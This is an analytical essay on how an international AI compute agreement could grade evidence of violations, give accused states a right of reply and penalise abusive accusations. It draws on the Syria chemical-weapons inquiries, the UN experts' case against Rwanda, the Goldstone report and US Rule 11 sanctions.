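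Expert panels have since summarised the standards in much the same way. Panels should rely on genuine, verified documents and, wherever possible, on what their own members observe on site. If they cannot visit a place, they look for several independent sources and give more weight to participants and first-hand witnesses than to people with second-hand knowledge.

The UN Security Council did not make these standards binding. Its *Resolution 1732* (2006) only "takes note with interest" of them and asks the Council's subsidiary bodies to take note as well. A later *Compendium* from the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions reports that some experts found the 2006 report useful. Representatives of the panels also wanted clear, public methods, partly because governments would then feel safer sharing information.

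An AI agreement could adopt the same preference for first-hand evidence, but visual inspection would be less useful than it is for finding smuggled rifles in a warehouse. An inspector visiting a data centre can count the chips but cannot see what those chips computed last month. Successfully repeating a workload would be better evidence of that than a visit. The agreement would therefore need to specify which evidence is best for each kind of accusation.

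### The confidence levels used in Syria

When the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism began work on Syria, it found no precedent for an inquiry into who had used chemical weapons, so it wrote its own standards. Its *Third report* (2016) sets out three levels of evidence that could support a finding. Under these standards, the panel would also report when evidence was insufficient.

| Level | Meaning |
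|---|---|
| Overwhelming | Highly convincing evidence |
| Substantial | Very solid evidence |
| Sufficient | Credible and reliable evidence that a party was involved in using chemical weapons |
| Insufficient | Not enough evidence for a finding |

It is hard to say how "highly convincing" evidence differs from "very solid" evidence, and the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism seems to have used the scale mainly as a single threshold. By October 2016 it had reached a conclusion in four of its nine cases, three against Syrian government forces and one against Islamic State. Its *Fourth report* (2016) describes the evidence in all four as "sufficient".

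The seventh report then said the panel was "confident" that Islamic State had used sulfur mustard at Umm Hawsh. That word is not on the scale, so a government could reasonably ask whether it meant more or less than "substantial". An AI panel should use only the terms its agreement defines, because a government looking for a way to reject a finding will examine every change of wording.

The Qmenas case shows how independent evidence can raise a grade. In August 2016 the mechanism was close to a conclusion about an attack there, but did not know whether a device dropped from a helicopter had contained explosives or chlorine. Two months later it had two witnesses from near the site who described a strong smell right after the impact. Patients had arrived at a hospital with symptoms of chlorine exposure, satellite images showed a patch of unhealthy vegetation, and a defence institute found that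 the crater was consistent with an object falling from high altitude. A dishonest witness could not have changed the satellite images, so the evidence did not depend on any one group of people.

The Binnish case remained unresolved despite additional evidence. The mechanism confirmed that someone had found a canister with traces of chlorine, but could not establish exactly when or where it was found, or connect it to any of several possible impact sites.

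The mechanism's own evidence was not fully independent either. It started from the findings of the OPCW's fact-finding mission and accepted the mission's material "as is", without checking its methods or whether its sources were truthful. The mechanism collected much more evidence itself, but a mistake by the mission about whether an attack had taken place could have affected both bodies' reports. Anyone who counted the reports as two separate confirmations of an attack would have been too confident that it had happened.

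The OPCW's later Investigation and Identification Team uses one test instead of a scale. It asks whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone carried out an attack. The OPCW (2026) equates this with having a sufficient and reliable body of information. A commission of inquiry on Syria that reported to the UN Human Rights Council used the same test. This standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and neither body expresses it as a percentage.

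In January 2026 the team applied the test to a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. It reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, and concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder. Like the mechanism, the team started from the fact-finding mission's conclusions, but it also examined the remains of the munition and obtained assessments from outside experts who had not worked on the incident before.

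A single test is simpler than a scale and gives governments fewer labels to argue about, but it does not show whether a case passed barely or easily. That may not matter much if a finding only leads to further discussion, but a government deciding whether to impose sanctions would want to know.

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical and biological security threats*, the hardest problem in Syria was presenting findings of responsibility so that governments could not argue endlessly about whether the evidence was reasonable and sufficient, rather than proving that someone had used chemical weapons. An AI agreement could reduce such arguments by defining its grades before the first case and illustrating each with hypothetical examples, but governments would still disagree about which example a real case resembled.

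### When the evidence favours the accused

None of these scales has a grade for innocence. "Insufficient" can mean that investigators looked thoroughly and found nothing, or that they never reached the site. Both an accused state and an honest accuser need the difference to be clear.

Two cases in which the Syrian government supplied evidence to the fact-finding mission show why. One was an alleged incident at Jober in August 2014. The OPCW (2015) said that the mission had found no hard evidence, either because it was unavailable or because it had never existed, and so could not say definitively whether the allegation was true.

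The second inquiry followed a request from Syria in August 2016. The OPCW (2016) reported that the mission could not "confidently determine" whether anyone had used a chemical as a weapon, but that none of the chemicals identified in the samples was likely to have killed the victims. Reporting both findings is more useful than reporting only the undecided result, because other governments can see which part of the accusation the evidence weakens.

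An AI agreement should have separate grades for "not enough evidence to judge" and "the evidence points to compliance". If inspectors have seen all of a data centre's records and successfully repeated its workloads, they should give the operator the compliance grade. If the inspected state kept them out of half the building, they can report only that they don't have enough evidence to judge.

### Confidence, seriousness and intent

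A grade that combines several judgments can mislead even if each judgment is sound. Investigators may be sure that something happened but unsure whether it was a serious breach, or whether anyone meant to break the rules. For example, the mechanism determined that Syrian forces had carried out air strikes at Kafr Zita on 18 April 2014, but it could not tell whether a munition had contained toxic chemicals or a conventional weapon had hit chemicals already on the ground. If the chemicals were already there, the pilots might not have known about them.

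The same distinctions would matter for AI, as three imaginary cases show.

| Case | Confidence that it happened | Seriousness | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors estimate a run at 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, with a possible error of 15% | Low, because the true figure may be below the limit | Slight | None |
| Inspectors find 5,000 undeclared AI chips, all switched off | High | Considerable | Unclear without purchase and planning records |
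| One employee reports a secret run of 10^26 FLOP | Low | Very great | Strong if the report is true |

A single label such as "medium concern" would fit all three cases without explaining any of them. It would also help a dishonest accuser, who could describe the third case as a "very serious finding" when only the allegation was serious. The panel should therefore report the three judgments separately.

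The investigating body need not judge seriousness and could leave that to the council, under criteria the members had already agreed on. The Investigation and Identification Team likewise establishes who did what but has no authority to make a final finding that a state broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A finding of intent needs its own evidence, such as falsified records or an order to hide chips. MIRI's draft goes too far by treating any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A deliberate violation may call for penalties, while an accidental one may need only a correction.

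### Responses to ambiguous evidence

Baker and colleagues propose several responses that become more severe as a case continues.

1. Clarification. Inspectors ask the operator to explain. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle most of these questions.
2. Focused investigation. Inspectors check the suspicious site or activity more intensively than they could afford to check every site.
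3. More intrusive checks. Inspectors get information that the agreement would normally keep from them.
4. A precautionary pause. In extreme cases, the operator switches off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. Partial penalties. Members impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, even though the evidence is still inconclusive.

Focused investigation has a precedent in nuclear inspections. When the International Atomic Energy Agency gets an ambiguous result, it may have a plant's entire stock of nuclear material measured again, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues expect that the cost of similar investigations would encourage AI operators to keep careful records. But an accuser could also seek an investigation to impose that cost on a rival, so each investigation should have a limited subject and a deadline.

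Checks can become more intrusive in small steps. A privacy-preserving test might normally reveal only whether a workload complied. If the result was unclear, inspectors could ask for a few kilobytes of detail. That is far less than a large model's parameters, which might fill terabytes, but it could still reveal a valuable training method. Next, the operator's own employees could examine its declarations. Foreign inspectors would read its code only as a last resort.

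A pause offers more protection than these checks but is easier to abuse. In the example of 10,000 sites, pausing every site after one alarm would stop 90 violators and 495 innocent sites. Pausing only those that failed two independent tests would stop 81 violators and about 25 innocent sites. At $2 an hour for each chip, switching off 100,000 chips for a week would waste about $34 million of computing time, and the delay to a rival's research could be worth far more to the accuser. A pause should therefore end after a few days unless inspectors report new evidence. A pause also cannot stop a violation at a site that inspectors have not found.

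Partial penalties are the most doubtful of the five responses. Baker and colleagues propose them because a state might otherwise commit one large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. This is a real danger. If ten unrelated incidents are each 40 percent likely to be violations, the chance that all ten are innocent is only 0.6 percent. But if the same faulty type of sensor could explain all ten, they may amount to a single incident, with a 60 percent chance of innocence. An accuser could also make many allegations to manufacture a pattern. The panel should first check that the incidents are independent and then judge the pattern as a separate case.

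### Matching consequences to grades

The response should depend on the grade, so that neither the accuser nor the accused can choose the response after seeing the result. The probabilities below come from the earlier example and would differ in a real agreement.

| Grade | Example | Chance of a violation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence points to compliance | A second independent test clears the site | 2% | Close the case and say so publicly |
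| Unexplained | One alarm | 15% | Ask for clarification |
| Unresolved | Two alarms, with a fifth of false alarms sharing a cause | 41% | Focused investigation |
| Reasonable grounds | Two independent alarms | 77% | More intrusive checks, and possibly a short pause |
| Established | Three independent alarms | 98% | The council considers penalties |

How serious an accusation is should affect some of these responses but not others. If a suspected run might be catastrophic, inspectors could reasonably pause it at 41 percent, because waiting for better evidence might be too dangerous. But a serious accusation does not make the accused more likely to be guilty, so it should not lower the standard for a penalty. Otherwise an accuser could get a rival punished on weak evidence by alleging something terrible.

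The probabilities also depend on the assumption that 1 percent of sites are violating the agreement. If the true figure were 0.1 percent, two independent alarms would raise the chance of a violation to only 24 percent. Nobody would know the true figure when an AI agreement began, and two governments could honestly estimate it differently. The panel should therefore publish the measured error rates of its tests and explain its reasoning, so readers can see how much a finding depends on the assumption.

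### Low grades that others quote as guilt

An accuser can quote any published grade short of innocence. Officials and journalists drop qualifications even from much stronger findings. In 2023 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out the Douma attack. The OPCW's director-general said "The world now knows the facts", although the same announcement named the standard of proof (OPCW, 2023).

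Reports on the mechanism's findings also left out some of the uncertainty. The United Nations' *Joint Investigative Mechanism Presents Its Third Report to Security Council* (2016) kept the phrase "sufficient information" but called Syrian forces "responsible", while the mechanism's definition of that grade refers to a party that was "involved". The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported the later finding on Qmenas by simply stating that Syrian forces were responsible. That was a fair summary of the conclusion, but a reader could not tell that the evidence had met the lowest of the three levels that allowed a conclusion.

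A government with a motive to mislead would probably quote "unexplained" or "unresolved" as if it meant "guilty". Confidentiality is the best protection at those two grades. The panel could inform the accuser and the accused but publish nothing until it had finished the next step. If someone leaked the result, the panel could release the full grade with its reasons.

Careful wording can also make a finding harder to misuse. "Inspectors do not know whether a violation took place" is harder to quote against the accused than "some evidence of a violation". The panel could also put the grade in the same sentence as the conclusion, so that no one could leave it out without altering the quotation. These measures would not stop a determined accuser, because governments can quote selectively even from careful statements, as the United States and China did with those of the test ban organisation in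 2026. But the accuser could make its charge even if the panel gave no grade, and a clear grade at least lets undecided states check what the panel said.

### A middle grade that shelters a violator

A guilty state might be content with a finding of "unresolved". It could delete records or delay inspectors until they had too little evidence for a stronger finding. Panel members might also choose the middle grade to avoid offending either side. The mechanism reached its findings by consensus, which could have encouraged such compromises, but inconsistencies in the evidence are enough to explain its five unresolved cases.

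An agreement can make the middle grade less attractive without punishing states that may be innocent. Suppose a state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a proven one. Inspectors prove 40 percent of violations, miss 30 percent and leave 30 percent unresolved. If the state keeps its gain in unresolved cases, it can expect to gain 0.2 by cheating. If further checks stop the secret project in those cases, the state gains nothing from them and can expect to lose 0.1 by cheating, which is enough to deter it.

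The panel should also have to say what evidence is missing, who holds it and when the panel will review the case again. If the accused state could easily supply a record and gives no good reason for withholding it, the extra checks should continue. If a fire destroyed the record, or the record contains military secrets, the accused state should be able to offer other evidence. Without these rules, the accused could keep a case unresolved by doing nothing, or the accuser could keep its rival under investigation by asking for more evidence each time.

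Evidence from unresolved cases should also be preserved. The OPCW had kept the munition from Kafr Zeita on its premises since April 2017, so the team could still examine it years later. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave investigators full access to the country. The resulting finding came more than nine years after the attack. An AI panel could preserve chip records, samples of stored data and even suspicious chips in the same way. A state that escaped a finding because inspectors lacked a method or a witness would then have to consider that they might later obtain one.

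## The accused state's right of reply

Even several independent pieces of evidence of a violation can mislead a panel if the accused state has an innocent explanation. The right of reply lets the state see the charge and answer it before the panel makes a finding. It has six steps.

1. Notice. The panel tells the state which rule it may have broken, where and when.
2. Evidence. The state sees enough of the case against it to respond.
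3. Time. It gets long enough to check its records and prepare an answer.
4. Draft. It comments on the draft finding.
5. Publication. The panel publishes the state's reply alongside the finding.
6. Reasons. The panel explains why it rejects any part of the reply.

Time to reply is of little use to an accused state unless the charge is specific. A state told only that it "exceeded the training limit" can do little except deny it. If it learns that the charge concerns 1,000 chips in one building in March, it can produce the logs for those chips. A specific charge is also riskier for a dishonest accuser, because the logs may disprove it.

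### Standards that bind and standards that advise

Franck and Fairley (1980) observed in *Procedural Due Process in Human Rights Fact-Finding by International Agencies* that most international organisations cannot punish states or are reluctant to do so, and increasingly turn to fact-finding instead. This is a reason to make fact-finding fair, because a published finding may be the only penalty a state suffers, and there may be no later trial at which it could correct a mistake.

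The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Fact-finding by the United Nations* (1991) covers some of the six steps. Under the declaration, the states concerned should have a chance to give their views on the facts "at all stages" of an inquiry. When the UN publishes the results, it should also publish those views if the states want it to. But the declaration does not mention how much evidence a state may see, how long it has to reply or whether investigators must give reasons for rejecting its answer. It also calls for investigators to keep what they learn confidential, which could become a reason to withhold evidence from the accused.

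The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration without a vote, but it is a recommendation, and most of it uses the word "should". The later *Siracusa Guidelines* (Bassiouni and Abraham, 2013) cover inquiries from their creation to their follow-up. More than 80 experts contributed, according to a member of the UN's Syria inquiry quoted by the publisher, Intersentia. ELAC (2017), an Oxford institute, lists the guidelines among many guidance texts. The guidelines are also advisory, and bind an inquiry only if the body that creates it adopts them.

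The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, binds its members and gives the inspected state a draft of the inspectors' final report. An AI agreement would need to include all six steps in its own text, because otherwise an accused state could only request them.

### Rwanda and the UN experts

In 2012 six UN experts were monitoring an arms embargo on rebel groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 26 June, in an addendum to their interim report, they accused Rwanda's government of helping to create, arm and reinforce M23, a rebel movement formed that May. Rwanda denied this in a 131-page response, which Congo Research Group's *Rwanda, the Group of Experts and the M23* summarises. Rwanda also complained that the experts had given it no right of reply.

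The experts answered in October with a letter describing a series of attempts to talk to the Rwandan government. They later attached the letter to the UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo's *Final report of the Group of Experts* (2012).

| Date in 2012 | What happened, according to the experts |
|---|---|
| March | Rwanda cancelled a visit to which it had invited them |
| 7 April | A meeting with the defence minister fell through after two experts had travelled for three hours and waited for five |
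| 14–17 May | Officials in Kigali, the capital, gave them 30 minutes, took note of their questions about support for M23 and did not answer |
| 9 June | Two senior officials discussed M23 with one expert |
| 25 June | The experts' coordinator described the addendum to Rwanda's foreign minister in New York, and her delegation offered no response |
| 26 June | The experts submitted the addendum |
| Late July | They visited Kigali to hear Rwanda's answer |
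| August to October | Rwanda refused five further meetings |

Given this record, Rwanda's claim that the experts never consulted it is hard to accept, but its complaint about short notice is stronger. According to diplomats whom Congo Research Group consulted, the experts' letter of 19 April requesting the May meetings did not mention Rwandan support for the mutiny that became M23. The experts replied that M23 did not exist when they wrote the letter and that the letter did mention the arms embargo. Rwanda apparently first heard the contents of the addendum one day before the experts submitted it. One day is too little time to check troop movements and telephone records, although Rwanda might have had longer if it had used the earlier meetings.

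The two sides also disagree about the New York meeting. Rwanda said it lasted 30 minutes and took place two hours before the submission. The experts said it ran from 9 to 11 a.m. on the previous day. Written notice of the charges and signed minutes would have prevented this dispute. The experts' final report also gives two different sets of dates for the July visit.

The experts handled the later steps better. They attached Rwanda's rebuttal to their final report and explained why they rejected it. For example, they had reported an account of training for M23 operations at Kanombe barracks. Rwanda said this was impossible at a site made up of living quarters, a hospital, a cemetery and support units. The experts toured the barracks and saw parade grounds and woods where soldiers could train. They added that "training" for experienced soldiers usually meant briefings and preparation, which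 any military site could host. This second argument makes the original claim less specific, and readers can see this because the experts published both sides.

But the experts were judging criticism of their own work, and they made no substantive changes to their findings. They may have been right. A writer for Congo Research Group who had coordinated the UN experts in 2008 concedes that some of the evidence was not conclusive but finds the whole case extremely compelling. An AI panel could still assign the accused state's reply to a member who had not worked on the draft.

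A reply can also strengthen or narrow a case. A Ugandan lieutenant told the experts in September 2012 that no Ugandans were supporting M23. In October a senior Ugandan police officer acknowledged that members of the security services were supporting it, but said this was not government policy. An AI panel might need a similar answer to find out whether a government had ordered a secret training run or a company had hidden it from the government.

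### Israel and the Goldstone inquiry

Israel refused to cooperate with a UN inquiry into the Gaza war of 2008–09. The UN Human Rights Council had appointed four investigators, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone. Their September 2009 report found evidence of potential war crimes by Israel and Hamas, including evidence that Israel had deliberately targeted civilians.

In the April 2011 newspaper article *Reconsidering the Goldstone Report on Israel and war crimes*, Goldstone (2011) wrote that the report would have been "a different document" if he had known in 2009 what he had since learned. The investigators had inferred intent in cases where they had no evidence for any other reasonable conclusion. Israel's own investigations had since indicated that its forces did not target civilians as a matter of policy. In the most serious case, the killing of some 29 members of the al-Simouni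 family, a commander had apparently misread a drone image. Goldstone regretted that the inquiry had not had such evidence, which he thought would probably have influenced its findings on intent and war crimes.

Israeli officials treated Goldstone's article as a vindication, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge reconsiders key point in report that accused Israel of war crimes* (2011). Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Goldstone Report refuted*, took him to mean that the report should not have reached its conclusions about Israel. That goes further than the article, in which he also confirmed some incidents involving individual soldiers and worried that Israel had concluded few of its inquiries.

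The other three investigators replied two weeks later in *Goldstone report* (2011), a statement published in The Guardian. They stood by their report, saying that "nothing of substance" had appeared that would change its findings. Israel had opened about 400 internal inquiries, but these were conducted by officers from the same command structure as those under investigation. The inquiries had led to 52 criminal investigations and, by then, two convictions, one of them for stealing a credit card. More than a third of the 36 Gaza incidents in the report remained unresolved or without a clear status. A UN follow-up committee had seen no sign that Israel was investigating the people who planned the operation.

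The investigators disagreed mainly about how much weight to give an accused state's investigation of itself. An unfinished military inquiry can cast doubt on an inference of intent without disproving intent. Goldstone's argument is therefore stronger on the al-Simouni case, which had a specific alternative explanation, than on Israeli policy as a whole.

The three investigators also said that the UN had no procedure for reconsidering such a report. An AI agreement should have one, since an accused state may find new evidence or decide late to cooperate. But if a state could reopen a finding at any time, it might hold back its best evidence until the panel had reached one. A state that had the evidence all along should have to explain the delay, and any extra monitoring should continue during the review.

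### What a panel may infer from silence

A state may stay silent because it is guilty, because it distrusts the panel, or because it wants to protect secrets. Goldstone himself thought the inquiry's original mandate was "skewed against Israel" and insisted on changing it. The 1991 declaration does not treat refusal as an admission of guilt. Under it, states are asked to cooperate, but UN investigators generally need a state's consent to enter its territory. A state that refuses has to give reasons only if it thinks this is appropriate.

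The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 on the Corfu Channel case, in which British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. Because Albania controlled the waters, the court let Britain rely more heavily on indirect evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against it for refusing.

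How much silence proves depends on what the panel asked for. In the invented figures below, the panel initially puts the chance of a violation at 10 percent.

| What the state withholds | Innocent states that would withhold it | Guilty states that would withhold it | Chance of a violation after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine power log | 10% | 80% | 47% |
| Code from a military data centre | 70% | 90% | 12.5% |

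A panel has good reason to investigate further if a state refuses to hand over a power log, but it should read very little into a refusal to hand over military code. Neither refusal comes close to meeting the standard of proof for a penalty. Ignoring silence would reward states for refusing to answer, but a panel should draw an inference only if it asked for a particular record, the state probably has it, and the state offers neither a good reason for withholding it nor a substitute. The inference should be limited to what the record would have shown. A withheld power log may support a claim that the chips were running, but it isn't evidence of whether anyone meant to build a superintelligence.

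### Evidence the accused cannot see

Rwanda wanted the names of the people who had spoken against it, arguing that it could not test anonymous testimony. The experts refused because their sources might be in danger. The experts said that the Rwandan authorities had followed them, questioned their interpreters and made people who had talked with them give official statements. During the July visit, officials mentioned suspected sources by name to see how the experts would react.

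Withholding names protects sources, but it also makes invented testimony harder to expose. The UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo tried to compensate by using more sources. It usually required at least three independent sources, but in the cases against Rwanda and Uganda it required five before naming an individual. It also placed some of the withheld evidence in UN archives. But the accused still had to trust the experts' judgment that the sources were independent and honest.

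Summaries of the evidence can help protect a source while still letting the accused state reply. A panel could tell the state that the charge concerns a particular building in March, without revealing that the evidence came from an engineer. But if only four people knew what happened there then, even that could expose the engineer. The panel could instead ask for records from five buildings over six months, which would reveal less but give the state more work and less idea of what it had to answer.

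Security-cleared experts could examine evidence that the accused government is not allowed to see. Some national courts use security-cleared lawyers for this, though the lawyers usually cannot discuss the secret evidence with the person they represent. If the United States accused China of breaking an AI agreement, it would be very unlikely to show satellite secrets to an expert employed by the Chinese government, but it might accept someone from a third country whom China had approved in advance. That expert could spot a technical error in the American analysis but might miss an innocent explanation because they could not consult the operator of the suspected facility.

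A reader independent of both sides would have the narrower job of reading the complete secret file and checking that the summary was fair. The reader could also look for evidence that helped the accused and for separate reports that came from a single source. The UN experts' archived material would have suited such a check. But the reader could not force an intelligence service to hand over everything it has.

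Scher and colleagues' draft for MIRI does not resolve this conflict. It requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and reveal them only when strictly necessary, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives. Read literally, the second rule could require the body to give China the name of a Chinese engineer who had reported a secret Chinese project. The draft should exempt whistleblowers' identities from that rule.

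The same duty would discourage the United States and China from giving the technical body secret evidence against each other. Scher and colleagues mention originator control as a possible model for protecting secrets. Under this rule, the recipient of intelligence needs the supplier's permission to pass it on. That would encourage governments to share, but the accused might never see the evidence. A sensible compromise would be to let such evidence support an inspection, but to let it support a finding of violation only if the accused had received at least a summary it could answer.

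### Thirty-six hours and five days

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. They chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten seemed too slow for AI, and they think even five may be too many. The draft does not specify what the complaint must contain. Nor does it give the accused a right to see a draft finding, have its reply published or receive reasons for the finding. The council may, but need not, arrange closed technical sessions, which could serve as a hearing.

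Five days may be enough for a first answer. An operator with good records could say who was using the chips, provide its logs, and repeat part of the disputed work. Repeating 1 percent of a 30-day run would take about seven hours on the same cluster, but repeating all of it would take another 30 days. A small country whose data centre belongs to a foreign company might need most of the five days just to get the records.

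An accuser could also exploit the deadline by sending ten detailed complaints on the same day. The technical body should be able to combine related complaints, extend the deadline and lend experts to a state that has too few of its own.

If a prohibited run is under way, however, five days may be far too long. The figures in the table are for a run that uses H100s at 40 percent utilisation and begins when the complaint arrives.

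| Chips | Time to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit | Operations after 36 hours | Operations after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 0.05 × 10^24 | 0.17 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 0.51 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5.1 × 10^24 | 17 × 10^24 |

A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass the limit long before the state had to acknowledge the complaint. A site that large would be hard to hide, and inspectors should already be there. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would get only about a sixth of the way to the limit in five days, but its run might already be almost finished when someone noticed it.

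A deadline long enough for the accused state to answer would be too long to stop a dangerous run, so the agreement should separate the reply from any emergency measures. The state would have to preserve its records as soon as the complaint arrived. If the evidence was strong enough, the operator would also save its work and pause the suspected run. At $2 an hour per chip, pausing 1,000 chips for five days would waste only about $240,000 of computing time.

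A possible timetable would be:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after notice | The state acknowledges the complaint and confirms that it is preserving records |
| 36 hours | It identifies the operator and says what the chips are doing |
| 5 days | It provides logs and a sample of work for inspectors to repeat |
| Up to 15 days | It completes its answer, if the panel agrees that it needs longer |
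| At least 5 days before the finding | The panel sends it a draft for comment |
| With the finding | The panel publishes the reply and its reasons, leaving out secrets |

If the accused state's chips stayed paused while it prepared its answer, it would gain nothing by stalling. An innocent state might rush its answer to get its chips running again, so it should be able to ask the panel to lift the pause before its full reply is ready, for example in exchange for letting inspectors watch the chips while they run. A guilty state might ignore the order to pause, and at a hidden site nobody would be there to enforce it.

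## Penalties for abusive charges and protection for honest ones

A state that clears itself of a charge will probably want its accuser penalised. But heavy penalties for failed charges would also deter honest governments from making accusations. An agreement therefore has to specify whether it penalises accusers for being wrong, for being careless or only for acting in bad faith.

### What a tribunal would have to prove

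Suppose a government accuses a rival of exceeding the 10^24 FLOP limit at a site with 1,000 chips. It estimates the run at 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, but inspectors find that the run used 0.90 × 10^24. The accusation was wrong, and it was also careless if the accuser assumed 40 percent utilisation when a declaration in its own files gave 35 percent. If the accuser's analysts had already worked out the lower figure and ministers made the accusation anyway, the government acted in bad faith.

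| Ground for a penalty | What the tribunal must establish | Where the evidence is | Honest accusers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge was wrong | The accused complied | At the inspected site | Anyone who makes a mistake |
| The charge was careless | The accuser skipped checks that a reasonable state would have made | In the request and the accuser's files | States with few experts, or with secret evidence |
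| The charge was in bad faith | The accuser knew that it was false | Inside the accuser's government | Few, if the tribunal demands strong proof |

A penalty for every wrong charge would be hard to apply, because an inspection may not establish whether a charge was wrong. In the earlier calculation, such a penalty also kept a government that was 60 percent sure of a real violation from making a charge.

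Carelessness is easier to judge, because the tribunal can compare the request with the information the accuser had. The agreement could list minimum checks, such as reading the accused state's declaration and giving a margin of error for any estimate. A country without AI experts might fail to do these checks despite acting in good faith, so the technical body should help on request.

Bad faith is the hardest to prove, and the term is ambiguous. It can mean that the accuser knew the charge was false or that the accuser had an improper purpose. Only a knowingly false charge should lead to a penalty. Rivals nearly always gain something by exposing each other, so a penalty for motive alone would also fall on accusers whose charges were true. A tribunal could infer that the accuser knew from a forged document, or from a government repeating a claim after seeing records that disprove it.

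### Why governments rarely call a request abusive

States have made so little use of challenge inspections that there is almost no record of councils ruling on abuse. The debate over Russia's 2022 complaint gives some idea of how governments behave. Some critics accused Russia of bad faith, but others, such as Norway, spoke only about the evidence.

Governments are understandably cautious about calling an accusation dishonest. A government that says another has lied may have to reveal how it knows, and it will still need the accuser's cooperation on other matters. It may also want to make an uncertain accusation itself one day, and would not want the precedent used against it. A council member that thinks a request is baseless can usually vote against it or abstain without saying whether the accuser was honest.

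An agreement could make the judgment less awkward by asking the technical panel a narrower question. The panel might report, for example, that the accuser had the correct utilisation figure three weeks before making the charge. The council would then only have to decide what followed from that fact.

### Whom each penalty deters

| Penalty | Most likely to deter | Least likely to deter | Main drawback |
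|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the inspection's costs | Poor states | Rich states | Rich states can treat it as a fee |
| Losing the right to complain for a time | States that rely on inspections | States that prefer to accuse in public | A real violation may go unreported |
| Losing a council seat for a time | States that use their seat to protect allies | States without a seat | It changes the votes in unrelated cases |
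| A published finding of abuse | States that need others to believe them | Governments that gain support at home from the quarrel | The accused can use it as propaganda |

The council could make costs weigh more evenly on rich and poor states by scaling them to each state's share of the United Nations budget. The United States pays 22 percent of that budget and the poorest members pay 0.001 percent each, so costs of $1,000 for one of the poorest would correspond to $22 million for the United States.

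A suspended state could keep a limited right to complain if, say, two states from other regions supported its request. Suspending a council seat would not work on the two-member council in Scher and colleagues' draft, because each member could veto its own suspension.

A published finding of abuse is easy to impose and would hurt a government that hoped to persuade neutral states. But the council could also use such a finding to smear an honest accuser, so the council should have to give reasons. American courts already have to do this under *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires any order that imposes a penalty to describe the conduct and explain the basis for punishing it.

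### Forty years of Rule 11

Rule 11 deals with baseless claims in American federal courts, which have tried both strict and lenient versions of it. According to *FRCP 11 Sanctions*, anyone who presents a document to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it has no improper purpose and that evidence supports its factual claims.

Before 1983 the test was whether the signer had acted in good faith. *Pro Se Litigants*, an article about people who sue without a lawyer, describes how the 1983 version replaced this with an objective test of whether the signer's inquiry was reasonable. The new version also required judges to penalise every violation they found. When a contractor sued New York City after losing access to redevelopment projects, the trial judge at first refused to impose a penalty. After an appeal, he ordered the contractor's side to pay legal fees, but noted that "the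 case was brought in good faith". *How the "Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2017"*, by the Center for Justice & Democracy, an American group that campaigns against limits on lawsuits, cites the case to show how mandatory penalties can fall on honest people.

*FJC Directions* (1991), published by the federal courts' research agency, the Federal Judicial Center, reports a broader study of the mandatory rule. Researchers searched 55,328 lawsuits in five court districts and found 980 in which someone had sought a penalty or a judge had considered one. Judges imposed penalties in 20 to 31 percent of their rulings. The amounts were mostly modest, and median payments to the other side ranged from $1,000 to $3,776. About three-quarters of the 205 penalties fell on the side that had brought the lawsuit.

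| Share of rulings that imposed a penalty | Against the plaintiff's side | Against the defendant's side | Against civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers, or their lawyers | Against everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 35% | 5% | 7% | 28% |
| District of Columbia | 27% | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 34% | 7% | 17% | 28% |
| Eastern Michigan | 35% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Western Texas | 36% | 23% | 23% | 33% |

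Plaintiffs' claims may have been weaker, so these figures do not show that judges were unfair to them. But in practice Rule 11 mainly penalised accusers, even though it also covers baseless denials. An AI agreement that punishes knowingly false charges should therefore make sure it also punishes knowingly false replies.

Civil rights cases were the main worry, because their plaintiffs often ask courts to extend the law. In Arizona, about 6.9 percent of civil rights cases involved a possible penalty, compared with 3.4 percent of contract cases. Yet judges penalised civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers less often than they penalised others. One explanation is that defendants were using requests for penalties to intimidate. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, 95 percent of judges who answered the question said at least some requests for penalties were themselves groundless, and 31 percent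 said many or most were. Half said a request usually made the lawyers more hostile to each other. Accused governments could also use a penalty procedure to intimidate, by answering every accusation with a demand to punish the accuser.

### Did the penalties discourage valid claims?

The evidence is mixed. One of the researchers, Thomas Willging, read the files of every civil rights case that had ended in a penalty in the five districts. He concluded that judges had not punished any good-faith argument for changing the law. Only 5 percent of the judges surveyed thought that Rule 11 had held back the law's development. However, judges see only the claims that people bring, and the files don't record sound cases that lawyers dropped for fear of a penalty. The researchers expected that lawyers might see the matter differently.

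Some penalties also appear to have been mistakes. Between 1984 and 1989, appeal courts overturned penalties in 69 published opinions. In about 13 of them, the appeal court also found, contrary to the trial judge, that the underlying claim or defence had merit. The committee that reviewed Rule 11 concluded that the rule sometimes caused problems for parties who needed documents from the other side to check their suspicions. An honest accuser under an AI agreement would often be in that position.

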